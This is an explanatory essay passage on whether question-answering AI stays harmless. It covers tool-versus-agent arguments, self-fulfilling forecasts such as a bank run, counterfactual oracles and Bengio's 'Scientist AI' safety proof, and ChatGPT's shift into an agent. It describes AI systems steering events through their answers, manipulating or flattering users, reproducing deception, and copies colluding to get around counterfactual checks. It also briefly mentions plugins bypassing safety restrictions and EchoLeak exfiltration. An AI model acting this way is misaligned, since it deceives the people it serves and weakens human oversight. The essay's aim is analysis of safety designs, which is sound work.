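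Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026. The publishers' case depended on an agreement that they would supply pages and Google would supply visitors, but Mehta found that they had described only an expectation of visitors. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote (quoted in Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). "It is simply how a general search engine works." According to Press Gazette, he had dismissed a similar case by two newspaper companies in March, partly because he did not regard Google Search and AI Overviews as separate products.

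Mehta dismissed the suits without deciding whether AI Overviews harm publishers' traffic. Like the judge in Starbuck's case, he had to assume that the alleged facts were true, and he decided that even so they would not break the law. He wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but that the economic effects of a new technology were a matter for Congress or regulators. The publishers can appeal. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, points out that Mehta also did not decide whether Google's use of their articles infringes copyright. Publishers have some reason for hope on that question, since an appeals court recently upheld a copyright ruling for Thomson Reuters against a company that had trained a competing legal AI product on its material.

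PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) mentions a trial in which Google pays about 100 publishers for contributing to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. Such payments could break the loop at its second step by replacing the income that visits used to bring. But they are more likely to go to large publishers with lawyers than to a gardening website, and they would do little for Stack Overflow, whose contributors never wrote for money.

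## Whether a system that only answers questions can steer events

ChatGPT did not need a goal to reduce the number of answers on Stack Overflow. A defender of the harmlessness argument could therefore accept every harm described so far and still hold premise 4, that the system has no goals. That premise matters because errors made without a goal push events in many directions, and people can notice and correct some of them. A system that selected its answers for their effects could push events the same way every time.

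### Google Maps as a model for AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for premise 4 in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. The institute was a nonprofit that expected advanced AI to pursue goals and wanted to make those goals safe. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* records his view that it had neglected a simpler option, which he illustrated with Google Maps. Google Maps plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and the software has no reason to trick anyone.

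Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A with its likely results and some alternatives. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise P in the world, so he called it a category error to say that a tool wants something. He accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

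Karnofsky distinguished this kind of tool, which needs no confinement, from the oracles he had seen the institute discuss, which were agents with their own goals that people had confined. Some people had objected that a tool must gather data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool could treat its data as fixed and, if more data would help, display a suggestion that people consider gathering it.

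Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He objected that "show the user a plan" is a short phrase for something nobody knew how to build. A general version of Google Maps would have to understand what the user wants, model the world, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain the result. He did not argue that every tool must secretly be an agent, and he allowed that a system which only displays plans might turn out to be the best design.

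Answers about a road map are easy to explain, but answers about other subjects are much harder. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full explanation includes billions of possible continuations. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't verify that the protein will fold as predicted. So the system has to choose what to tell people, and its designers have to define what makes one explanation better than another.

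Yudkowsky thought the obvious definitions would go wrong, and borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and near, and the patient, in despair, commits suicide. The prediction has come true, and the disease is gone at no cost. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a discussion from the same year, adds that the system does not count the death as a success. It looks for answers that are correct and cheap, and this one is both. If the designers scored answers by how good the results were, a useful falsehood could score higher than the truth.

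The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Karnofsky is right about Google Maps, because the software scores routes and nothing scores the display by what drivers do after seeing it. Yudkowsky's worry applies when something scores the answers by their effects. Karnofsky also imagined programmers writing the calculation and the display as separate steps, and he accepted that some routes to advanced AI might not allow this. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so nobody writes those steps separately. Whether premise 4 holds for such a model depends largely on what its training rewards.

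### The purpose stated and the purpose meant

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described a more general form of the problem half a century earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. Likewise, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner. The warehouse might fill with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier.

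Wiener also rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Programs that played draughts could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He worried that a machine might act so fast that people would understand what it was doing only when it was too late to stop it.

His machines act, so these examples do not show that a system which only answers questions is dangerous. But a forecasting system also has a stated purpose, usually accuracy. This leaves out the main reason people want accurate forecasts, which is to prepare for or prevent bad events. The omission is harmless in a rain forecast, which does not affect the weather, but it can matter a great deal in forecasts about other people.

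### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that influence the outcome they predict, which they call performative. In one example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. This prediction is self-fulfilling because the response to it helps make it true. A public forecast can also fail because people respond to it, which was the last of Merton's five causes. If an app forecasts that a road will be clear, so many drivers may choose that road that it becomes jammed.

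Such effects are common. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that they occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people, which is a little too strong, since a forecast nobody acts on changes nothing.

The mathematics uses three symbols. θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the pattern of outcomes that follows once people respond to that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the penalty the model gets when the outcome is Z. A model is performatively stable if

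θ_PS = arg min_θ E_{Z ~ D(θ_PS)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

E stands for the average, and "arg min" for the settings that make it smallest. A model is stable if, with the world its predictions bring about held fixed, no other model would predict better in that world. Retraining a stable model on new data would leave it unchanged.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest penalty when the world is allowed to vary too:

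θ_PO = arg min_θ E_{Z ~ D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

The only change is that D depends on the θ being tested. A model can therefore reduce its penalty either by predicting the world better or by making the world easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the forecast probability of heads is q, the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2 × (q − 0.5), and the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the true probability exactly 75%. A forecast of 83% is too high, because it raises the true probability only to about 77%. But its expected penalty is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable forecast, because the outcome is more predictable, so a system that minimised its expected penalty would overstate the probability of heads.

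### A forecast that causes a bank run

The effect can be much more serious when people respond suddenly. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the forecast is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If it is 30% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 99%.

Only two forecasts match the world they produce. When a forecast equals the true probability p, its expected squared error is

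p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

| Forecast | True chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 |

Forecasts of a 2% and a 99% chance that the bank will fail would both prove accurate, but the 99% forecast, which causes a run, has about half the error. Over a hundred such banks, a system that forecast 2% would be badly wrong about twice, and one that forecast 99% about once. If training rewarded only accuracy, and the system's forecasts could affect its reward, training would favour the forecast that causes the run. The logarithmic score, another common penalty, ranks the two forecasts in the same order.

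The score favours predictable outcomes, which are only sometimes disastrous. In this example, forecasting a run scores better only because a bank is slightly more likely to fail without a run than to survive one. If a calm bank had a 0.5% chance of failing, the calm forecast would have an expected error of about 0.005 and would score better. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* includes the general problem in a list of worries about oracles, noting that a system can make questions easier to answer by changing or controlling what they are about.

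Comparing the system's forecasts with events, the usual way to check a forecaster, would not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that the data a stable predictor induces cannot refute its optimality. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, compares stable points to echo chambers. A regulator reviewing the failed bank would find that the system had forecast 99% and had been right. To see what went wrong, the regulator would have to know what would have happened without the forecast.

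Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the penalty has a suitable shape and small changes in the model have only small effects on the world, repeated retraining leads to a stable point, and every stable point lies close to the optimum. The bank example violates the second condition, because moving the forecast from 29% to 30% raises the chance of failure by 97 percentage points. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points settle on the model with the highest penalty. Real depositors do not all react at one threshold, and many have deposit insurance, so the bank example shows what is possible in principle but is little evidence of how often it would happen.

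### Which training creates the pressure

Whether a forecaster would come to favour the run depends on how its developers train it.

| Training | Pressure towards the run |
|---|---|
| Fit the model to a fixed archive of past banks | None, because its forecasts cannot change what happened to them |
| Retrain it each year on new data | No search for the run, but a run can become permanent once it starts |
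| Reward published forecasts for their accuracy | Direct |
| Keep whichever version has the best record on published forecasts | Indirect, through selection |
| Reward answers that human raters prefer | None towards the run, but some towards pleasing answers |

Yearly retraining is the least obvious of these. If a model starts by forecasting 2%, about 2% of banks fail, and retraining leaves the forecast unchanged. But if a fault in the data once produces a forecast of 35%, depositors withdraw their money, nearly all the banks fail, and the next model learns to forecast 99%, even though retraining involves no search for that outcome. By contrast, when developers reward published forecasts, a system that occasionally tries a high forecast will receive more reward for it, and training will reinforce high forecasts.

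None of this requires the software to want things as people do. Training can select answers for their effects without giving the system foresight or a sense of self. For practical purposes, that is enough to refute premise 4, whether or not philosophers would call the result a goal. But this selection pressure does not undermine the premise for a system that learned only from a fixed archive.

The difference is one of degree, according to a commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an online summary of a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his team. The commenter describes one extreme as training a system on a company's share price, with many actions a second over several years, which would almost certainly produce a powerful agent. Today's reinforcement learning for language models, which rewards them for results, is much less extreme. The other extreme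 is training that scores an output directly, regardless of its effects.

### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

One remedy is to reward the system for accuracy but remove any benefit it gets from influencing people. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers. Its first design, the counterfactual oracle, chooses each answer as if it expected nobody to read it.

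An automatic process hides a small share of the answers, say one in a hundred, from everyone. These hidden answers, called erasures, are the only ones that count towards the system's reward, and they are scored on how well they match what then happens. In the bank example, no depositor sees a hidden forecast, so the bank has a 2% chance of failing whatever the forecast is. A hidden forecast of 99% would have an expected squared error of about 0.96, compared with 0.0196 for a forecast of 2%. The system does not know in advance which answers will be hidden, so 2% is its best answer every time. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point in causal terms: the actual state of the world no longer influences the reward, so the incentive to influence the world disappears.

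Counterfactual oracles suit warnings particularly well. Suppose a different bank has a 60% chance of failing unless the government rescues it, and the government steps in whenever a published forecast reaches 30%. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 60%, the government rescues the bank, and the forecast turns out wrong, which is what people want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this argument for questions about future risks, where the most useful predictions are those that lead people to prevent the predicted event.

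The method works badly for other questions. A traffic forecast that assumes nobody will read it will be wrong as soon as thousands of drivers follow it. Some of the erased answers will also be ones that people needed. And a hidden answer can still affect the world, because people can draw conclusions from its absence, as depositors may if a daily forecast about their bank fails to appear one morning.

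Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry. A system that can only choose from a short list cannot give a persuasive speech or a plan with a hidden purpose. But this limit would not help the first bank, because the single word "unsafe" could start the run.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues explored a related approach in "Conditioning Predictive Models" (2023). A user describes a situation and has the model predict what someone would observe in it, instead of asking the model for advice. For example, a user might ask for the paper that a large group of scientists would publish after ten more years of work on a disease. For the bank, the user could specify a world in which nobody publishes a forecast.

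Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that a predictor could reproduce another AI system's deception, even if the predictor is accurate and has no aims of its own. If AI systems write most of the best research ten years from now, accurately predicting an excellent paper from that time means predicting what an AI system would write, and that system might be deceptive. The researchers suggest choosing conditions that make human authors likely and not asking for work too far beyond what people can do. These precautions reduce the danger but also limit how much the predictor can contribute.

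### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The counterfactual oracle may still have the goal of getting a high score, and the erasures keep that goal from causing harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead want to train a system that is very unlikely to develop goals. Their Predictor, the central part of a design they call Scientist AI, estimates the probability that a statement is true.

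The Predictor's training data keep facts apart from claims. If a company's website says a product is safe, the data record that the company made this statement on a certain date. The Predictor has to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe. Separating facts from claims is meant to stop it from learning to imitate human writing, including the parts that express ambition, flattery or deceit.

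Training then uses only this fixed archive. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating a given set of initial beliefs on the data. No part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause. This rules out both rewarding published forecasts for accuracy and keeping the version with the best live record. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant. Events after deployment may enter the archive for a later model, but only as ordinary evidence.

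The Predictor can still estimate the effects of its own answers. In fact the design depends on it, because a forecast should remain correct after people have read it. If x is the known information, y the statement "the bank will fail" and q the number to publish, the condition is

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Q is the Predictor's estimate, and "do" means that someone publishes the number. For the first bank, both 2% and 99% satisfy the equation. The surrounding software, not the Predictor, selects which one appears. It must follow written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted harm.

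For the bank that the government might rescue, no forecast can match the chance of failure that results from publishing it. Forecasts below 30% are too low, because without a rescue the bank has a 60% chance of failing, and forecasts of 30% or more are too high, because they trigger a rescue. The software may then publish the forecast that comes closest. If a rescue cuts the chance of failure to 1%, that forecast is 30%, which triggers the rescue and is wrong by 29 percentage points.

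A guardrail gives further protection. Before releasing an answer, the software uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. Releasing a 99% forecast for the first bank would raise the odds of failure from 1:49 to 99:1, a factor of nearly 5,000, so any sensible limit would block it.

Bengio and colleagues use a simple example to show what the training requirement achieves. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up is whatever the system forecasts, provided the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so requiring accuracy does not stop the system from steering the number. It could lead the number towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below +10 and 25% whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor must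 treat a future and its mirror image alike, so it cannot favour +10 over −10. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still pull the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

### What the proof assumes

Even with honest training, chance might produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in just the pattern needed to let a disaster through. The paper's main theorem limits how likely this is:

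P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of randomly initialised Predictors with similar training error. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If R is one in a hundred and C is 1,000, the limit is 10, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

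The proof takes only a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues say themselves that the theorem is just algebra once one grants that C is finite. Its practical value depends on both numbers being small, and they have proved neither. They argue that C should be small because nothing in the training points towards dangerous Predictors. Their argument about R, the sparsity condition, is that a serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a chatbot slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, and the Predictor has to misjudge 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

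0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. A single blind spot, such as a tendency to underrate harms that build up slowly, could produce most of the 10,000 errors. The true share might then be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. Nobody can currently calculate R or C directly. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

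The sparsity argument is weaker for the bank run, because one published number is enough to cause it. The guardrail would let that number through only if the Predictor were very wrong about its effects, and the theorem is meant to cover very large errors as well as numerous ones. But there is less reason to think one large error is rare than to think 10,000 coordinated errors are.

The argument also assumes that nobody has manipulated the data or the initial beliefs, that training gets close enough to its target, and that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor's probabilities were ideal. It offers safety relative to what the evidence supports, which may differ from the truth. If the archive contains too little about a new danger, an honest Predictor can underestimate it. The theorem does not cover harm from such honest mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose caused by poor data, or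 harm by people who deliberately misuse accurate answers, such as a poisoner. Bengio and colleagues also leave hostile queries, several Predictors working together and agents built on top of the Predictor to other research. The paper describes requirements for a system and does not report building one.

### Objections to the non-agentic approach

Some of the most direct criticism appeared under the summary of the 2025 paper, which proposed an earlier version of Scientist AI. One commenter thought the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. A program that grades chess moves by quality is a classifier, but if someone plays the move with the highest grade, the same program is a chess player, with no change to its internals. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify a model as harmless without examining how it is used.

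The defender who had described the spectrum of training methods replied that using an oracle's answers does not give it the worrying property of an agent. An agent's outputs depend on what people will do with them, so the same result follows even if people try to prevent it, whereas a true oracle's outputs depend only on what is correct. This reply is good for most questions, but the defender explicitly set aside self-fulfilling predictions, where correctness alone does not determine the answer.

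The first commenter also argued that counterfactual questions fail if AI systems collude. For instance, an oracle whose own answer stays hidden might still benefit from what other copies tell their users. Another objection was that several models of the world may fit the same data, so a very capable system could choose among them, perhaps without anyone noticing. The 2026 paper partly addresses this, because a Bayesian posterior averages over the possible models instead of picking one. But a real Predictor could only approximate that average, so it would still have some freedom to choose.

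A third participant suggested that goal-directed training may be a more efficient way to reach a given level of ability. If so, developers who avoid it may need much more computing power to match the result, and the extra power might bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion claimed to know how large this effect would be.

### What this means for AI summaries

The proof does not apply to today's summarisers. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary language models first learn to imitate human writing, which may pass on human drives. Many then learn from human ratings, so they learn from how an answer affects the person rating it. The Predictor does not start from an existing language model. A company could not make AI Overviews "disinterested" in this sense by adding an instruction or a filter.

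The danger that the proof addresses also hardly applies to systems that only retrieve and summarise information. A summary about green potatoes contains no forecast, and a rater who judges an answer within minutes cannot reward it for later causing a bank to fail. Most of the evidence that AI systems pursue unintended goals comes from agents with tools. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, review several incidents from 2026, all involving such agents, from a break-in at the software company Hugging Face to an assistant that cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waiting list.

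Question-answering systems do face pressure to please their users. Bengio and colleagues treat flattery by language models as a present-day case of misalignment, and note that it can harm vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs. A company that tuned its summaries to bring users back would also be rewarding the system for influencing what people do, even if every employee thought of the product as a tool. So premise 4 is mostly right about current summarisers, but less secure for products tuned on what users do next.

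A summary can also start a bank run even if nothing pushes the system towards causing one. If many people search for a bank's name after a rumour and read in the summary above the links that customers are worried about their savings, more of them may withdraw their money. Newspapers could already cause bank runs in the same way.

Forecasting services come closest to the bank example. A service trained only on questions whose answers are already known cannot improve its score by influencing events. But if developers also reward its published forecasts for accuracy, and enough investors read them, training puts pressure on it to influence events, as in the bank example. This pressure would probably be weak for now, because most forecasts don't change what people do, but it would grow with the size of the audience.

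## Whether a question-answering tool stays one

Many people who worry about AI accept that a system that only answers questions is fairly safe, but doubt that it will stay limited to that. For example, an AI forecaster trained only on questions with known answers may have no goals, but its owner can later retrain it or connect it to a trading account. Some expect customers to prefer systems that act. Others point out that a short program can turn a question-answering system into an agent, or that a capable tool, when asked for the best plan, may recommend that people let it act. People often present these arguments as one warning, but they need different evidence.

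### The pull of usefulness

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that there is an economic incentive to turn tools into agents. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and people who ask for stock tips want to make money. A tool leaves the last steps to a person, which slows them down.

Gwern supports this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a share h of the total time, speeding up every other step can never make the whole process more than 1/h times as fast. Suppose software takes 55 minutes to prepare an insurance decision and a clerk takes 5 minutes to check it. Here h is 5/60, so better software can make the process at most 12 times as fast. Once the software needs only one minute, making it instant would save one more minute, while removing the clerk would save five.

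The law accounts only for time, though. Suppose checking a decision takes the clerk 5 minutes, the clerk catches a mistake in one decision out of 100, and each mistake would lose the company 1,000 minutes of work. Checking then saves 10 minutes per decision on average, so the company keeps the clerk. If newer software makes a mistake only once in 1,000 decisions, checking saves one minute on average but still takes 5, so the company no longer has reason to keep the clerk. The argument therefore depends on errors becoming rare or minor as well as on speed.

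People may also come to do more harm than good when they check an AI's work. In "advanced chess", where each side is a person with a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, and lists a 2019 report by Eric Drexler that concludes the opposite, that narrow tools will win in the market.

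### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern also claims that agents will be better than tools at answering questions. Part of the argument is that an agent can always choose to only reply, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. This is true but not very informative, because it leaves out how much data and computing power it would take to find that agent.

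The more substantial part is choosing what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a seal fails, to the nearest degree. Picking temperatures at random would take on the order of a thousand tests. If the engineer starts at 500 degrees and keeps testing the middle of whichever half contains the answer, it takes about ten, since 2^10 = 1,024.

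But the saving comes from choosing the tests well, and a tool could do that by displaying "test 500 degrees next" (Karnofsky had made much the same suggestion about gathering data). The engineer can easily carry out ten such suggestions, but nobody could carry out ten million, which is why Gwern's best example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. But all of this self-play happened inside a simulated game. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, it displayed its moves on a screen and a member of the DeepMind team placed the stones.

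Gwern uses "agent" more broadly than this, to include systems that only display things but learn from the effects of what they display. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It then switched to reinforcement learning, which takes later effects into account, and a lead researcher called the result YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The new system still only showed people a list of videos. Gwern suspects that Google Maps is a "secret agent" in the same sense, because Google presumably tests versions on drivers and keeps those that raise usage. If so, a product can acquire the kind of goal that premise 4 rules out, even if it gains no new power to act.

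In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak instead compared a text predictor to a forklift. A forklift makes its driver stronger but has no plans of its own, and Barak thinks a text predictor can add intelligence to a person or a program in the same way. He estimates that 99.9% of the computing power used to train a model like GPT-3.5 went into predicting text, and the rest into making it a useful chatbot. A model could not take trillions of training steps if it had to act and wait for a reward each time.

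Barak's figure is probably out of date, because companies now do much more training that rewards correct results, as with reasoning models. His argument still counts against the idea that intelligence has to come mainly from acting. It doesn't show that question-answering tools will remain tools, and Barak doesn't claim that it does. If what makes a system an agent is a thin layer outside the predictor, adding that layer should be easy.

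### A few lines of code

When OpenAI first connected ChatGPT to other services, it explained that a language model can only "emit text", and that following instructions in the text takes "another process". That process is usually a loop:

1. Software gives the model a goal and a list of available tools, such as a browser or a calendar.
2. The model writes a reply that names a tool and what to do with it.
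3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next.
4. The cycle repeats until the model writes a reply that names no tool.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies this loop to robots and notes that its control flow fits in a few lines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds practical limits, such as a maximum number of steps and a rule for calling a person when the system stops making progress.

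An example from engineering shows how little may separate an AI that answers questions from one that acts. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) concerns software that simulates materials such as sand as large numbers of separate particles. With a chatbot, an engineer copies a suggested command into the simulation by hand and copies the result back into the chat. In the newer setup, a connecting program lets the AI run commands and read the results itself. The engineer still asks the questions and judges the answers but, in the paper's words, "stops relaying" commands and results.

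A programmer could convert the email summariser described at the start in the same way, by writing a script that archives every message whose one-line summary contains the word "newsletter". The model would produce the same text as before, but some of its summaries would now cause messages to be archived.

Even if a question-answering tool is easy to turn into an agent, that doesn't guarantee the agent will be capable. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability 0.95^20 ≈ 36%. At 99% per step, the probability rises to about 82%. Early attempts had this kind of trouble. *Optimality is the tiger, and annoying the user is its teeth* describes an attempt in January 2023 to get ChatGPT to run a scheme for collecting paperclips by calling itself repeatedly. ChatGPT seemed to understand the idea but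 was not good enough to get very far.

### A tool that recommends an agent

That experiment was based on a story that illustrates the planning argument. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), someone asks a text model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. When asked for a better way, it writes a short script that would prompt the model for ideas, have it turn each idea into code, and run the code. The model produces the script because letting a capable model try many ideas at once is a plausible way to get paperclips, not because it wants to become an agent.

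Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote the paper on counterfactual oracles, had made the argument more generally in *Tools want to become agents*. If a person asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available, that plan will use those resources as effectively as possible. The AI system is itself one of the resources, and may be the most effective one. Armstrong concludes that for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". This need not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme with that side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

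The title overstates the case. A tool that ranks plans by how well they work might put such a plan first, but that would not mean the tool wants anyone to adopt it. People could read the recommendation and decline, as the user in the paperclip story does. That safeguard fails if the plan is too complicated for them to notice what it would do.

Some readers objected that a tool does only what it is asked. One pointed out that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks for Tunbridge Wells. Another thought that an instruction to do a limited task "and stop" would rule out creating an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits the tool but not the contents of the plan. This seems right, but it applies only to tools that can choose among very open-ended plans. Google Maps can choose only among routes, and no route gives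 it control of the car.

"Almost any goal" is also too strong. Someone who needs a visa by Friday mainly needs an appointment at the consulate, and an agent might add little. The argument works best for large, competitive goals where speed and constant attention matter, such as running a business. People already have their own reasons to want an agent for those goals.

### Byrnes's case for stopping at oracles

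Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that the pressure towards agents, even if strong, may be a reason to stop at oracles. He assumed that researchers had solved the technical problem of building an honest and very capable oracle, and asked only whether competition would make such an oracle pointless.

Byrnes argued that whatever kind of AI society adopts, it will have to agree not to build some more powerful but less safe design. A cautious agent, for example, will be less effective than a reckless one. Oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) offer a fairly clear place to stop, with the rule that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". Outside inspectors could at least hope to check compliance with this rule, while checking whether an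 agent is cautious enough would be much harder. A rogue employee might also be able to make a cautious agent dangerous with only a small change, but would probably need a larger one to make an oracle dangerous.

Byrnes also thought an oracle's disadvantages might not be permanent, because people could ask it how to build a better oracle or a safe agent.

If a loop of a few lines is enough to convert the tool, anyone with unrestricted access to the model faces a low barrier, which weakens the claim about rogue employees. Byrnes acknowledged that the barrier might not be very high and would depend on how developers built the oracle and controlled access to it. One critic objected that people could remain formally in charge while approving whatever the screen displayed. Another expected companies to describe each upgrade as just another narrow system, exempt from a rule about general intelligence.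 In 2022 Byrnes added a note saying that the essay has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking. The point about inspection still seems to hold, since it is easier to verify that a system has no connection to the outside world than that it uses one responsibly.

### ChatGPT from 2022 to 2025

ChatGPT stayed close to Byrnes's rule for less than four months. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, it could only write replies, and its knowledge ended around September 2021, according to TechCrunch. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced a web browser and connections to a dozen outside services for a small group of users.

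OpenAI limited the browser to GET requests, which fetch a page but do not submit a form. The company said, correctly, that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. Even a page's address can carry private information out, as in the EchoLeak attack. Byrnes had thought an oracle probably would not have an internet connection, so by that standard ChatGPT stopped being an oracle once it could retrieve web pages.

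Other plugins went further on the same day. SlashGear's *OpenAI Broadens ChatGPT Capabilities By Adding Plugin Support* describes how Instacart's plugin could fill a shopping cart with the ingredients for a week of meals, after which the user clicked through to a checkout page. OpenAI reported that its own testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. It also said that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch.

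In February 2024 OpenAI began testing a memory feature that carried details between conversations. In January 2025 it released Operator, which could click and type on websites, followed by deep research in February. Deep research could not interact with websites, and Operator could not analyse data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*.

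OpenAI merged the two in July 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), described ChatGPT as having "its own computer" and suggested asking it to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The agent could also read a user's email and documents if the user connected them, according to the release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025). In September, OpenAI let American users buy from some Etsy sellers inside the chat, once they had confirmed the order. It has since marked the July announcement as outdated and directs readers to newer products for this kind of work.

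Google's AI Overviews still only display text in late 2026. Google instead put account access and the ability to take actions into separate products, such as Daily Brief and Gemini Spark.

### How the arguments fare

The economic argument fits this history well. OpenAI gave customer demand as a reason for plugins, and it combined deep research with Operator, each of which could do something the other couldn't. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that companies build agents because it "makes business sense", and quotes OpenAI, Microsoft and Google promoting them in 2025.

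Two of the facts fit Gwern's argument less well. First, people still have to approve purchases, the step where the argument would most lead one to expect them to drop out. The Instacart user of 2023 had to click to pay, and in 2025 ChatGPT agent still needed the user's input to check out, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT. It also required supervision for sensitive tasks. This may mean only that mistakes with money are still too costly, as in the example of the insurance clerk. Second, AI Overviews have billions of users but cannot act. Someone who wants to know about green potatoes has no use for an agent, so demand for agents does not necessarily reduce demand for summaries.

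Gwern's claim about intelligence also has some support. OpenAI trained its deep research tool on tasks that required it to use a browser, and a system that learns which searches to run should write better reports. But testing the claim would require comparing the tool with a system that had used the same computing power only to predict text, so the tool's success alone is not a test.

The plugins worked much as the argument about conversion predicts. OpenAI put descriptions of the available services into the text the model read, and other software carried out the model's requests. For longer tasks, however, OpenAI did more than add a loop to an existing chatbot. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT agent as a new model. A few lines of code can probably turn any good question-answerer into some kind of agent, but making a reliable one has so far taken further training.

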